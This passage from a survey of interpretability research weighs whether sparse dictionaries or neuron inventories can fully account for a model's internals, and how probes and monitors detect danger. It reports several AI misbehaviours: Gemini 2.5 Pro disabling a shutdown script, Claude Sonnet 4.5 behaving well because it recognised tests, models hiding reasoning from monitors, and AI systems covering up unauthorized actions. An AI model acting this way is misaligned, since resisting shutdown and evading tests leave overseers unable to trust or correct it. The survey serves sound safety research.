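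Their test on artificial data checks more directly whether dictionaries recover features. They created 3,200 known features, some much more common than others, and trained dictionaries with exactly 3,200 latents. All four dictionary designs explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, and the fourth recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common.

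### Latents that disappear when an adjective is added

*Beyond a Bag of Features* (Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak, August 2026) tested 200 series of phrases in which a noun gained up to five adjectives. The adjectives typically switched off between 20% and 60% of the latents active on the noun itself, and more adjectives switched off more of them. If those latents were a list of the concepts present, as people often read them, "yellow shovel" should activate the latents for "shovel" and some for "yellow".

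Absorption could explain some of the losses, since a latent for a more specific concept might take over, although dictionaries designed to reduce absorption showed a similar pattern. In the middle layers, about 60% of the lost latents had been active at an earlier layer. At the layer where they were lost, about 80% of these latents had values near zero on the noun, so the adjective had not strongly suppressed them.

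People may be misreading the dictionary. A model might represent a yellow shovel differently from a shovel, perhaps because different words are likely to follow. If so, the latents should change too, and it would be a mistake to treat them as a list of concepts. Either way, someone who monitors a few latents for a dangerous concept could lose track of it when a user adds an innocent detail. Bolik and colleagues tested only adjectives before nouns, so it is unknown whether this happens with dangerous concepts.

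### A complete list of the wrong units

Suppose a future dictionary has no reconstruction error and a correct label for every latent. It would have no remainder, but like the dictionary with nine colour-and-shape latents, it could still lack an entry for blue. If a later layer did something harmful whenever the model represented blue, a reader would have to notice that "blue square", "blue circle" and "blue triangle" all led to the same behaviour, which would be easy with three shapes but very hard with thousands.

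The evidence about dictionaries therefore weakens both sides of the dispute. If training a dictionary can produce unlabelled latents without any odd computation in the model, those latents give less reason to doubt that the inventory is complete. But labelled latents then also give less reason to trust it, and attributing the unlabelled ones to the dictionary does not show what the model contains.

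### An inventory of neurons

One way around these problems is to list parts that the model already has. Each MLP consists of neurons, and each neuron computes one number from the incoming vector and writes a fixed direction in proportion to it. For an MLP with *N* neurons,

$$\text{MLP}(\mathbf{x}) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} a_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{w}_i$$

where *a*ᵢ is the activation of neuron *i* and **w**ᵢ is the direction it writes. This looks like a dictionary's decoder, but it is exact. A list of neurons has no reconstruction error, and nobody has to choose its width or random seed.

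Researchers turned to dictionaries because neurons seemed to respond to several unrelated things, and the leading explanation was superposition. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay published by the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata recalls that the median neuron in a small model Anthropic studied in 2023 scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability. In a project Cammarata started at OpenAI, only about 1.7% of neurons were interpretable by the most generous measure.

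Cammarata now thinks that he and others misread the evidence. In InceptionV1, an early image model, almost no neurons in the last layer were interpretable. With ordinary improvements to the architecture, and no change in size or training data, 99% to 100% were. Cammarata also argues that many neurons that seem to detect unrelated things began by detecting one thing and gradually added others related to it. For example, a neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself".

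Neurons in current language models can have positive or negative activations, and Cammarata counts the two sides, or poles, separately. He estimates from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B that about 90% of poles have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and about 2% to 4% are not yet understood. He warns that these figures depend on how many weak activations one counts and on what one regards as a single job.

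Tigges, Kowal and colleagues reported more detailed tests on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (November 2026). They switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations each time the model ran, and its loss rose by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents run experiments on neurons and write descriptions of them. Given a neuron's description, a judge model could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy.

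In a harder test, the researchers switched a neuron off and replaced its strong activations with ones predicted from the description. This undid 73% of the damage that such a replacement could undo. The agents could also write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a 10-billion-token collection.

Research from outside Goodfire supports part of this view. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that describing a model's computation takes no more neurons than dictionary latents. But *NeuronScope* (2026) assumes that a neuron can have several distinct meanings and explains each one separately. For example, it splits one neuron's uses into a group about causes and another about prepositions. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons have unrelated functions.

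### What a neuron inventory leaves unexplained

Labels for neurons are incomplete too. In a model with a million neurons, nobody would understand 2% to 4% of the two million poles, or 40,000 to 80,000 of them. The 95% accuracy also comes from a comparison with random text, which broad labels can pass as easily as they pass the detection tests for dictionaries.

Weak activations are another remainder. They belong to neurons on the list, so in that sense the inventory includes them, but the descriptions mainly concern strong activations. A 2.9% rise in average loss could hide important exceptions. If the model's usual loss were 2, the rise would be 0.058, which could include the effect of removing about 5,800 features like the earlier hypothetical one, each active on one token in a million. Removing weak activations would leave intact the mechanisms that use strong ones, but it might break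 a mechanism that combined many weak ones.

The inventory also covers only MLPs. If a phrase many pages earlier changed a model's behavior, attention would have to carry that information forward. A list of neurons might show how the model used the information, but not how the model retrieved it. To account for the whole model, researchers would need a similar inventory for attention, which is not made of neurons of this kind.

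The results may also depend on the text that researchers use. In a LessWrong reply, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks Goodfire to identify its texts and to try more unusual ones, such as attempts to get round a model's safety training, random strings of words, and patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt itself. The post gives no evidence that the neuron descriptions fail on such inputs. But a safety guarantee has to cover them, and a neuron with one clear role in ordinary text could have another in text that researchers never tried.

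### Computation without separate features

Lewis Smith of Google DeepMind has a more basic objection to inventories. In his essay on the strong feature hypothesis, he accepts that models represent some things as directions, but doubts that all of a model's computation works this way. He draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between explicit and tacit representations. A written rule that knights move in an L shape is explicit. A chess program could also follow the rule tacitly, through many small procedures, with no part that represents the whole rule.

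Smith argues that some knowledge has to be tacit. A chess program may have an internal picture of the board, but it still has to use that picture to choose a move. If using the picture required another explicit representation, using that one would require a third, and so on without end, so at some point the program just has to compute. In the same way, finding a feature for Arabic text shows that a model represents the language, but does not explain how the model recognises it.

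He also points out that a feature can have a specific function without a meaning people would recognise in the text. For example, a variable that counts how many times a program has repeated a step helps the program run, but may match nothing in its input or output. The tests for labels could leave such a feature unlabelled even if a dictionary captured it perfectly.

One reader asked what experiment could distinguish computation that does not use features from computation that uses features people cannot understand. Smith replied that it would help to find a structure that is clearly useful but does not fit the description of a feature. Some evidence already contradicts the simplest view of features, in which each one is a single direction. Leask and colleagues cite a finding that GPT-2 represents the days of the week in a circle, which needs at least two dimensions.

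Smith's doubt threatens a neuron inventory less directly. All of an MLP's computation passes through its neurons, even any that does not use separate features, so a full list of neurons would not leave any of it out. But if a dangerous tendency were tacit, it could be spread across thousands of neurons, each with an accurate and harmless label.

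## The case that safety work does not need a complete inventory

If even a full list of neurons can miss a dangerous tendency, completing the list may be the wrong goal. An inventory that leaves many latents unexplained could still help people find a hidden goal in a model, monitor the model's use, or explain why it misbehaved. Researchers can judge the inventory by how well it serves these purposes, regardless of how many latents lack labels.

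Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which built *Gemma Scope*, moved towards this view after testing its own dictionaries on a practical task.

### Detecting harmful requests

In their March 2025 post, Smith and colleagues asked whether dictionaries could help detect harmful requests. The alternative was a linear probe, a simple classifier that multiplies each number in the activity vector by a learned weight and adds the results. A probe needs examples labelled as harmful or harmless, but no dictionary. Smith and colleagues expected a classifier built on a few meaningful latents to do better on unfamiliar prompts, because it would have fewer chances to pick up accidental patterns in the training examples.

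They used activity from layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. The 4,046 training prompts combined harmful requests with ordinary instructions. Some harmful prompts included jailbreaks, wordings meant to get around a model's safety training. Other prompts only looked harmful, such as a request to count the words in a dangerous question. Another 3,850 prompts came from other collections, with jailbreaks and disguises that had not appeared in training.

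The score was the AUC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. The linear probe scored 1.0 on familiar prompts and 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. No single latent could fit even the training prompts. Classifiers with about 20 latents handled familiar prompts well but did distinctly worse than the probe on unfamiliar ones, though the team had predicted the opposite. Training the dictionaries further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

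The parallel study *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found similar results. Dictionaries did not seem to help even when labels were scarce or unreliable.

### Whether the comparison tests completeness

Sam Marks, an Anthropic researcher, replied that classifiers with few latents do not test whether a dictionary is complete. He argued that even if a dictionary perfectly broke the activity into understandable latents, these classifiers might not generalise much better than ordinary probes.

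A little algebra shows why. If **w** holds the probe's weights, *f*ᵢ is the activation of latent *i*, **d**ᵢ is the direction it writes and *c* is a constant, then

$$\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x} = \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{d}_i) + \mathbf{w}\cdot(\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}) + c$$

The second term is the part of the probe's score that comes from the reconstruction error. A perfect dictionary would make this term zero, but a classifier limited to 20 latents would still lose the contributions of all the others. If harmful intent is a loose idea that involves hundreds of latents, 20 may be too few. A perfect dictionary would also have latents for accidental patterns in the training prompts, and the classifier might use those. Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, still thought a complete and crisp decomposition should have done better.

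The problem may also lie in the encoder. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi et al., 2026) attributes dictionaries' recent failures on unfamiliar data to the way the encoder computes all the activations in one pass. Searching for the best combination of latents for each input separately improved results substantially, even with a dictionary learned by a sparse autoencoder. A dictionary can therefore contain useful directions that its encoder fails to activate correctly.

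Marks's objection does not apply to another of DeepMind's tests, in which Smith and colleagues trained linear probes on the dictionary's full reconstruction. If nothing were missing, the reconstruction would match the original activity. The score fell by 0.0018 on familiar prompts and by 0.048, to about 0.95, on unfamiliar ones. At that score, the probe would rank about one pair in 20 wrongly instead of one in 1,000. The dictionary had left out information that helps to identify harmful requests, though the loss barely showed on familiar prompts. The test doesn't show whether Gemma itself uses that information.

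### Why DeepMind changed its strategy

After these results, the team gave dictionary research a lower priority. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) later explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that they had also stopped trying to fully reverse engineer neural networks. They cited superposition across layers, persistent reconstruction error, and behaviour that unfolds over many steps and tool calls. In addition, when researchers remove one part of a model, other parts can compensate, which makes such experiments hard to interpret.

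They also thought they had measured the wrong thing. For much of 2024, they had tried to reduce reconstruction error at a given level of sparsity without knowing how small the error needed to be, or what reducing it further would let them do. They now prefer proxy tasks, which are measurable problems in current models that stand in for problems expected in future ones.

Their main example comes from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. The rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly fallen to 0%, but largely because the model had become better at recognising tests. The researchers found a direction for this awareness from a single pair of contrasting prompts. When they subtracted it from the model's activity, the rate rose to about 8%. They did this with only a very incomplete understanding of the model, and dictionaries did no better than this simple method.

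Success on a proxy task can mislead too. Nanda and colleagues give the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now". It might score perfectly on a benchmark but miss strategic deception entirely. They describe full reverse engineering as one bet among several, not as impossible. One of their arguments may have weakened since, because the neuron inventory that Tigges and colleagues published in November 2026 has no reconstruction error, although it leaves out attention.

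Another objection to completeness would apply even to a perfect inventory. *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, an essay in AI Frontiers, argues that it may be impossible to explain a terabyte-sized model briefly enough for people to grasp. This is a serious problem if someone has to understand the whole inventory at once. Software could reduce the problem by searching a long inventory for dangerous entries, but people would then have to trust the software.

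### Anthropic's turn to monitoring and investigation

Lindsey gave several reasons for Anthropic's similar change of focus in December 2026. One is that reading a model's output and written reasoning may become a less reliable way to catch problems.

A year earlier, DeepMind had found written reasoning very useful. In one experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. Its written reasoning suggested that it was trying to follow two conflicting instructions. When the researchers stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority, it always complied, so they did not need to examine its internal activity.

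That approach works only if the model writes down the reasoning that matters. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Anthropic is therefore putting more work into monitors that read internal activity directly, although Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be the main defence.

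A partial inventory can also help investigators explain real incidents. Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up unauthorized actions. Investigators want to know what the model was "thinking" and what in its context influenced its decision. Because they start from a known event, a partial inventory can give them a useful answer if it happens to include the relevant features.

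Some newer tools do not use an inventory. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one copy of a model to describe an activity vector in words and another to rebuild the vector from the description. In a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases in which Claude believed it was being tested but did not say so. The training rewards accurate reconstruction but does not directly reward true descriptions, so the researchers checked their findings with other methods.

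### Discovering unknown concepts

Linear probes did well on harmful requests partly because people already knew what to look for and had labelled examples. *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (Peng, Movva et al., 2026) argues that dictionaries may be less effective for acting on known concepts but are especially powerful for discovering unknown ones. It finds that this distinction separates the existing negative results from the positive ones, and it proposes uses in auditing and safety, as well as in the social and health sciences.

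DeepMind's team made a small discovery of this kind. In an early version of their experiment, one of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless prompts seemed to be about question marks. The team then noticed that only the harmless collection contained questions. They corrected this and other formatting differences before the final comparison, and the corrections probably helped the linear probe as well.

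Nanda and colleagues credit dictionaries with more substantial discoveries. One is that language models represent whether they know facts about a particular person or thing. Researchers could make a model invent facts about unfamiliar names, or answer "I don't know" to simple questions, by increasing the activity of the latents involved. In another study, dictionaries helped researchers find a hidden goal that their colleagues had trained into a model.

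None of these discoveries required a complete inventory, but dictionaries were not always necessary either. Kantamneni and colleagues found similar dataset faults by looking at the text that a linear probe scored highest. The discoveries also do not show how much the dictionary missed.

Marks attributes only about 35% of interpretability's expected value to finding problems nobody had anticipated. He sees more value in correcting a known problem when no data isolates it. One test used a classifier that was meant to identify people's professions from short biographies but could rely on their gender instead. Researchers used a dictionary to remove gender's influence without any examples labelled by gender. Marks later noted that deleting certain words also worked well, so the task was easier than he had thought.

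### An inventory of one safety domain

Some researchers limit the inventory to subjects that concern them. In *Safe-SAIL*, Weng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) catalogued latents for pornography, politics, violence and terror in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model. They had a language model rewrite thousands of queries to remove the sensitive concept and change as little else as possible, and looked for latents that were active on the original queries but not on the rewritten ones. Another model labelled these latents, and the researchers tested how well each label predicted its latent's activity.

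The published catalogue has 1,758 labelled latents. Those for pornography include latents for adult website names, slang terms and patterns in web addresses.

Before building the full catalogue, Weng and colleagues compared dictionaries with different levels of sparsity. The table covers those for the MLP output at layer 17, each with 20,480 latents.

| Latents active per token | Average squared reconstruction error | Safety latents found |
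|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.0346 | 366 |
| 200 | 0.0191 | 1,160 |
| 500 | 0.0125 | 775 |
| 1,000 | 0.0061 | 264 |
| 2,000 | 0.0004 | 0 |

The dictionary with the smallest reconstruction error had no latents that met the criteria. Each token activated a tenth of its latents, so few could respond to only one subject. Reducing reconstruction error can therefore make an inventory less useful for a particular purpose, which supports the view that reconstruction error is a poor target.

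The catalogue has weaknesses even within its four subjects. In the dictionary with the most safety latents, the average correlation between predicted activity based on a label and actual activity was 0.29, so the labels accounted for only about 9% of the variation. The number of latents found also depends on the cutoffs, and nobody knows how many features the model has for these subjects. Weng and colleagues chose the subjects in advance, so a danger outside them, such as a hidden goal, would not appear in the catalogue.

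### What this position gives up

A partial inventory can reveal a danger but cannot rule one out. Nanda accepts this limit. *Whatever the Odds* (James Henry, 2026) quotes him as optimistic that interpretability can "demonstrate misalignment, but failure to do so tells us little".

No other method currently provides the missing assurance. The tests of Sonnet 4.5 showed that a model can behave well because it recognises a test, and models can now solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. Descriptions of internal activity may be wrong. Nanda sees no path to a deep and reliable understanding of what AIs are thinking, according to Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours.

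In the comments on the DeepMind team's post, one reader complained that much of the AI safety field no longer tries to solve misalignment, and called pragmatic interpretability another step in that direction. Another did not expect anything to "solve" the problem but thought partial approaches could greatly reduce the risk.

Whether several imperfect methods are enough depends partly on whether they miss the same dangers. Suppose again that a model has a 10% chance of containing a dangerous mechanism. If the mechanism is present, three methods would detect it 50%, 60% and 70% of the time, and none of them gives false alarms. If their failures are independent, all three would miss a mechanism that is present 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 6% of the time. Three clean results would then lower the chance of danger to about 0.7%, compared with 3.2% for a clean result from the best method alone.

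Suppose that a fifth of dangerous mechanisms are of a kind that all three methods miss, and the same detection rates apply to the rest. Together, the three methods would miss 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.06 = 24.8% of dangerous mechanisms. Three clean results would lower the chance of danger only to about 2.7%, four times the earlier figure.

Sonnet 4.5 is an encouraging case because changing its internal activity revealed misbehaviour that ordinary tests had missed. But a very rare trigger would probably escape both testing and the dictionary. A monitor might catch the mechanism when the trigger appeared in use, but the model could already be acting on the trigger by then.

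## What the reconstruction error contains

Any danger that no latent captures must lie in the reconstruction error. Researchers disagree about whether this error is noise, features the dictionary has not yet learned, or computation that dictionaries cannot express. Noise would not undermine the coverage claim. A wider dictionary might learn the missing features, but no dictionary, however wide, would capture the third kind of error.

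### Splitting the error in two

Engels and colleagues tried to separate these possibilities by measuring how much of the error a very simple function of the model's activity can predict. Write **e**(**x**) for the error, **x** minus **x̂**. They looked for the matrix **B** that predicts it best:

$$\mathbf{B}^* = \arg\min_{\mathbf{B}}\ \mathbb{E}\,\lVert \mathbf{B}\mathbf{x} - \mathbf{e}(\mathbf{x}) \rVert_2^2$$

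The prediction is the linear error, and whatever it misses is the nonlinear error:

$$\mathbf{e}_{lin}(\mathbf{x}) = \mathbf{B}^*\mathbf{x} \qquad\qquad \mathbf{e}_{non}(\mathbf{x}) = \mathbf{e}(\mathbf{x}) - \mathbf{B}^*\mathbf{x}$$

(The fitted prediction also includes a constant, which these formulas omit.)

For example, suppose one coordinate of the activity takes the values 0, 0.5 and 2 equally often. A dictionary with no latent for this coordinate makes errors of 0, 0.5 and 2, which a linear map predicts perfectly by copying the coordinate. A dictionary that has the latent, but with a threshold of 1, makes errors of 0, 0.5 and 0, and the best straight line explains only about 8% of their variation. The two dictionaries make the same error on a token with the value 0.5, but over many tokens the missing latent produces a linear error and the threshold produces a mostly nonlinear one.

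Engels and colleagues ran Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama-3.1-8B on 300 texts of 1,024 tokens, using dictionaries from *Gemma Scope* and *Llama Scope*. They skipped the first 200 tokens of each text because early tokens are easier for dictionaries to reconstruct, which left about 247,000 activation vectors. They fitted the linear maps on 150,000 of these and tested them on the other 97,000.

The linear map explained between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error vector, depending on the dictionary, and it explained less for wider and less sparse dictionaries. A weighted sum of the numbers in **x** predicted the error's squared length better, explaining 70% to 95% of its variance, although the fit was poorer in the first and last few layers. The token, the number of active latents and the length of the activity vector were much weaker predictors, except in the earliest layers.

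The linear map that predicts the error does more than correct for reconstructions being too short. *Gemma Scope* reconstructions are about 10% shorter than the original vectors. If the map only corrected for this, the predicted error would point in nearly the same direction as the original vector, with a cosine near 1. The actual cosine was about 0.5.

The dictionaries therefore miss some directions systematically, but those directions may not mean anything. Random variation already present in the model's activity would be part of **x**, so a linear map could copy it too.

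### What a wider dictionary leaves behind

In the middle layers, the nonlinear error stayed roughly constant as dictionaries widened, provided that the number of active latents stayed the same. For layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, with about 60 latents active per token, Engels and colleagues fitted a curve to the total fraction of variance unexplained at width *W*:

$$U(W) = 0.186 + 2.708\,W^{-0.317}$$

They estimate that the nonlinear part of the error stays constant at 0.122 as dictionaries get wider. The curve's floor is 0.186, so the remaining 0.064 is linear error that also does not shrink. They attribute the error that does shrink to features that wider dictionaries learn. The table gives this breakdown for three widths.

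| Latents | Total unexplained | Features learned by wider dictionaries | Linear error that remains | Nonlinear error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 31.1% | 12.5% | 6.4% | 12.2% |
| 1,048,576 | 21.9% | 3.3% | 6.4% | 12.2% |
| 1 billion (extrapolated) | 19.0% | 0.4% | 6.4% | 12.2% |

Amodei suggested that even a small model may contain a billion concepts. If the fitted trends held that far, a dictionary with a latent for each of them would still leave 19% of the variance in this layer unexplained.

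The fitted results may not hold for larger dictionaries, since the widest one in the fit has a million latents. In layers further from the middle, the nonlinear error fell somewhat as the dictionary got wider. It also fell when more latents could be active at once, so the error floor must depend partly on the dictionary.

The pattern holds for individual tokens as well as on average. Tokens with high reconstruction error under the 16,000-latent dictionary also had high error under the million-latent one. On a sample of 100 tokens, the linear error shrank as dictionary width increased, while the nonlinear error mostly stayed the same.

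### What the nonlinear part might be

To interpret these results, Engels and colleagues assume that the model's activity is a sum of separate features plus a dense component, which could be noise or anything else that does not break down into a few directions. If a dictionary learns the *m* most common features, its error has three sources:

$$\mathbf{e}(\mathbf{x}) = \underbrace{\sum_{i>m} w_i\,\mathbf{y}_i}_{\text{features not learned}} + \ \text{Dense}(\mathbf{x}) + \text{Introduced}(\mathbf{x})$$

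Here **y**ᵢ is the direction of feature *i* and *w*ᵢ is its strength. Introduced error is the difference between the learned features and the dictionary's imperfect version of them. Engels and colleagues suggest that the linear error consists mostly of unlearned features and the dense component, and that the nonlinear error is mostly introduced error.

Much of the reconstruction error may come from features already in the inventory. Suppose a latent for French has the value 2.6 when the feature's true strength is 3. The missing 0.4 counts as reconstruction error, even though the inventory already has an entry for French.

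The researchers checked their method on artificial activity with known components. They took a dictionary's reconstructions, treated them as a model's real activity, and added noise at different stages. Their estimates of the dense and introduced parts correlated closely with the noise they had added (0.98 and 0.90). But the method did not work on sums of random vectors. Its reliability on real activity depends on the model's features being arranged much like the latents a dictionary finds.

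They also trained new dictionaries on the linear and nonlinear parts of one dictionary's error. After about 100 million tokens, the dictionary for the nonlinear part left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the linear part, and labels for its latents scored about five percentage points lower. Both results are consistent with the nonlinear part having fewer clean features, but the differences are small. If one part were mostly features and the other mostly distortion, one might expect a much wider gap.

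When Engels and colleagues replaced the encoder with a slower search for the best combination of latents on each token, the total unexplained variance fell by only 3% to 5%, and the nonlinear part barely changed. This makes it less likely that the nonlinear error comes mainly from latents the encoder failed to activate. The cause could instead be imperfect directions in the dictionary, the limit on active latents, or structure in the activity that is not a sum of separate features.

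Some of the nonlinear error may also come from features that the dictionary has not learned. Gemma 2 9B's vectors have 3,584 numbers, and if the model stores far more features than that in superposition, a linear map cannot read each one without interference from the others. Engels and colleagues accept that the nonlinear share is only an upper limit on the error that the dictionary introduces.

### Combinations and context

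In *Feature Integration Spaces*, Claflin (2026) proposes that part of the error reflects how features combine. For example, "surprise" suggests joy when combined with "birthday" but anxiety when combined with "diagnosis", and a simple sum of features would miss this difference.

Claflin trained a dictionary of 50,000 latents on a middle layer of OpenLLaMA-3B, then trained a second network to predict the dictionary's error from the active latents. The second network reduced the error by 23%. Adding up latents with new weights produced 95.5% of the correction, and interactions between pairs of latents produced only 4.5%. Pairwise interactions therefore seem to account for about 1% of this dictionary's error, although more complicated combinations could account for more. Claflin notes that a much larger dictionary might learn the additive part.

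The problem may lie in how dictionaries treat time. Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, point out that the usual training objective treats each token separately and assumes about the same number of active latents at every position. But in the two models they studied, activations took more dimensions to describe as a text went on, and the preceding 500 tokens could account for up to 80% of the variance in a token's vector. This fits the observation that early tokens are easier to reconstruct.

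Lubana and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a dictionary allowed too few active latents must use different latents for nearby vectors. For example, the vectors for successive days in a story about someone's week might form a smooth path, which the dictionary would split into unrelated pieces. Their alternative method first predicts what it can of a token's activity from earlier tokens, then applies a sparse dictionary to the rest. It performed better than standard dictionaries on sentences that initially mislead the reader and at finding the boundaries between events in a story.

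This proposal gives the clearest account so far of what dictionaries might be unable to express. But structure that a dictionary handles badly need not end up in its error, because the dictionary may rebuild the activity quite accurately with latents that make no sense individually. The structure would then be in the unlabelled latents.

### How much the error harms prediction

If the error were noise that the model ignores, inserting the dictionary's reconstruction would not raise the prediction loss. Many researchers report the rise as loss recovered, which compares it with the damage from replacing the activity with zeros:

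$$\text{loss recovered} = 1 - \frac{L_{dict} - L_{orig}}{L_{zero} - L_{orig}}$$

*Resurrecting the Salmon* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby, 2025) and *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (July 2026) both use this measure. It tends to flatter dictionaries because it compares them with setting a layer's activity to zero, which more or less destroys the model, so almost anything looks good by comparison.

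*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (November 2026) gives figures for the rise itself in nine models. The table shows five of them, with losses in nats. In the bypass version, the activity along the direction of greatest variance skips the dictionary and is added back unchanged afterwards.

| Model | Original loss | Rise with dictionary | Rise with bypass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 3.11 | 0.089 | 0.084 |
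| Gemma 2 9B | 2.88 | 0.080 | 0.078 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.73 | 0.089 | 0.086 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 2.51 | 0.115 | 0.065 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 2.97 | 0.238 | 0.213 |

A rise of 0.08 in loss makes the correct next token about 8% less likely on average. If setting Gemma 2 9B's activity to zero raised its loss to 12.45, the score for guessing evenly among its 256,000 tokens, the dictionary would have recovered 99.2% of the loss.

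The reconstruction error looks worse when measured by effective compute, the amount of training compute that would produce a model as good as the one with the dictionary inserted. Loss falls slowly as compute increases and approaches a floor set by the unpredictability of text, so a small rise in loss can correspond to a large drop in effective compute.

Suppose, for illustration, that the gap between a model's loss and this floor shrinks in proportion to compute raised to the power −0.15. If the gap is 0.5, a rise of 0.08 in the loss leaves the model as good as one trained with 37% of its compute. If the gap is 0.1, the same rise leaves it as good as one trained with 2%. An error that raises the loss equally in two models may therefore destroy much more of what the stronger one has learned. The 2024 estimate of 10% for GPT-4 is also a percentage of training compute.

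Both the linear and nonlinear parts of the error contribute to the damage to the model's predictions. When Engels and colleagues added either part back to the reconstruction in Gemma 2 9B, the predictions improved roughly in proportion to the size of the part restored. The linear part may have helped slightly more than its size would suggest.

The bypass results show that the source of the damage varies between models. A single direction accounted for 44% of the rise in loss in Qwen 2.5 7B, but less than 3% in Gemma 2 9B.

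### Comparison with random changes

In March 2024, Wes Gurnee reported that reconstruction errors in GPT-2 changed the model's predictions about 2 to 4.5 times as much as random changes of the same length did. Gurnee called the errors pathological. The result suggested that dictionaries were systematically losing something the model used.

The result depends on what counts as a random change. Gurnee's random vectors were equally likely to point in any direction, but a model's activity varies much more in some directions than in others. If nearly all the variation lay in 100 of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, a random vector would have only about 13% of its squared length in those 100, and most of the change would fall in dimensions where the activity barely varies.

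Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, tried fairer comparisons on about 2 million tokens. One used the difference between two real activation vectors from elsewhere in the data, and another used the difference between two artificial vectors with the same average and pattern of variation as real ones. An earlier attempt by Heimersheim and another colleague had moved the activation towards a random vector, which also removes part of the original activation and so makes the random change look more harmful than it should.

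With the new comparisons, most of the gap disappeared. At layer 6, reconstruction errors and artificial differences of the same length had nearly the same effect on predictions. The effects matched less closely at other layers, and Lee and Heimersheim do not explain why. Claflin later found a ratio of about 3 in OpenLLaMA-3B, but again used random vectors of Gurnee's type for comparison, so the finding does not contradict Lee and Heimersheim's result.

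The correction removes the evidence that errors are unusually harmful, but they still damage the model's predictions. An error that does as much damage as the difference between two real activity vectors must lie largely in directions that the model uses. The artificial vectors contained no features, only noise with a realistic spread, yet they did almost as much damage as the real ones, so average damage to predictions cannot show whether the error contains features or noise of this kind.

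### Dictionaries for a single subject

Training a dictionary on different data tests more directly whether its error contains missing features. In August 2025, O'Neill and colleagues trained dictionaries for layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B and 9B on about 195,000 medical questions, roughly 50 million tokens. On medical text, these dictionaries explained 15% to 20% more of the variance than *Gemma Scope* dictionaries did, and replacing the model's activations with their reconstructions harmed its predictions less. Their latents included ones for infectious mononucleosis and for hair cells in the ear.

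The remaining error was smaller, and a linear map could predict less of it. This supports the view that much of the linear error consists of features that a dictionary could learn but has no room for, because other features are more common in its training text. The nonlinear error was harder to remove.

Some of the gain may have come from the format of the text. About 183,000 of the questions came from a single collection of medical entrance exams, which is much more uniform than medical writing in general.

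O'Neill and colleagues conclude that a dictionary of reasonable size can learn all the features required for one subject. Their measures are averages, so they cannot show that none are missing. The approach could still matter for safety. They cite earlier work in which dictionaries trained on chat data had features for a model's refusals, but dictionaries trained on general text did not, so the choice of text had left out a feature plainly relevant to safety.

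### Error in attribution graphs

Researchers who trace how a model reaches an answer have to include the error, because later layers use it. Anthropic's attribution graphs replace a model's MLPs with a dictionary that spans several layers, hold the attention patterns fixed, and show which latents influence which others. The replacement alone would not exactly reproduce the model's output, so the graphs include error nodes that supply whatever the dictionary failed to rebuild. These nodes have no labels, and nobody has divided them into smaller parts.

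According to *What is the functional role of SAE errors*, a post from a project at AI Safety Camp, error nodes often considerably influence the answer, especially for complex, rare or unfamiliar prompts. A graph is therefore least complete for the prompts where a safety investigator would most need it.

The project studied error nodes in Gemma 2 2B with an older, related method, using *Gemma Scope* dictionaries. The prompts were phrases like "The girls that the assistants hate", where the next verb must agree with "girls". The researchers kept the 16,433 prompts on which Gemma's output clearly favored the correct verb form. They scored each intervention by how much of this advantage remained. A score of 1 meant all of it remained, and 0 meant no more remained than when every node was set to its average value.

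Replacing the residual-stream error at the last token with its average, in all but the final two layers, reduced the score to 0.13. Restoring about 25 latents in layers 18 and 19 to their normal values then raised the score to between 0.75 and 0.85. Restoring only the latent for a plural subject was not enough. Gemma seems to use something in the error to compute latents that the dictionary contains. An inventory could label those latents correctly and still not explain how they became active.

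Replacing the error with its average might make the later layers fail simply because it produces activity unlike any they received in training. A commenter suggested testing this by separating the linear part of the error from the nonlinear part, because if only the nonlinear part mattered, its role might just be to keep the activity close to normal. The researchers replied that when they copied error nodes from a plural prompt into a singular one, Gemma moved towards the plural verb. The error must therefore carry some information about the particular prompt, although the failure could be partly due to losing that information and partly due to the unfamiliar activity.

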